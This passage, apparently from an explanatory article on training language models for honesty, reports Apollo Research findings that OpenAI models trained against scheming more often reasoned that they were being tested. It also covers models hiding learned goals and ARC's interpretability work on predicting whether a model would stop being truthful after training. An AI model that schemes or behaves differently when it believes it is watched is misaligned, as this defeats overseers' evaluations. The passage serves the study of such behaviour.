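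Even a clear improvement may come partly from the model recognising that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI, reports that after OpenAI's models were trained directly against scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own), they more often reasoned explicitly that they were being evaluated. The share of samples with such reasoning rose from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini and from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3. Jagadeesh's study also found gains on real conversations, so test awareness is less likely to explain all of its improvement.

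The evidence favours a limited version of the warm-up argument. Rewarding honesty where a model already knows the truth can improve its honesty elsewhere, sometimes in very different situations. Teaching it more facts may not have this effect. The results are also much weaker for goals a model has learned to hide than for goals it has read in a prompt.

### Hilton's work since 2022

Hilton planned to continue working on truthful models at OpenAI, and later in 2022 co-authored the study that taught GPT-3 to express its uncertainty. Hilton has since moved to ARC and is vice-president of research there, according to *Returning to ARC*.

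ARC is trying to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour. Researchers can run a model many times to measure how often it solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but they cannot yet predict that rate by analysing its internal calculations. ARC hopes to find such explanations automatically, use them to predict how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, and then design better training objectives.

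This addresses the extrapolation problem more directly than training on additional questions does. If researchers understood why a model answers truthfully during training, they might be able to predict that it would stop once it believed training was over. ARC's director thinks explanations probably exist but gives less than even odds that finding them will be practical. The director also puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%.
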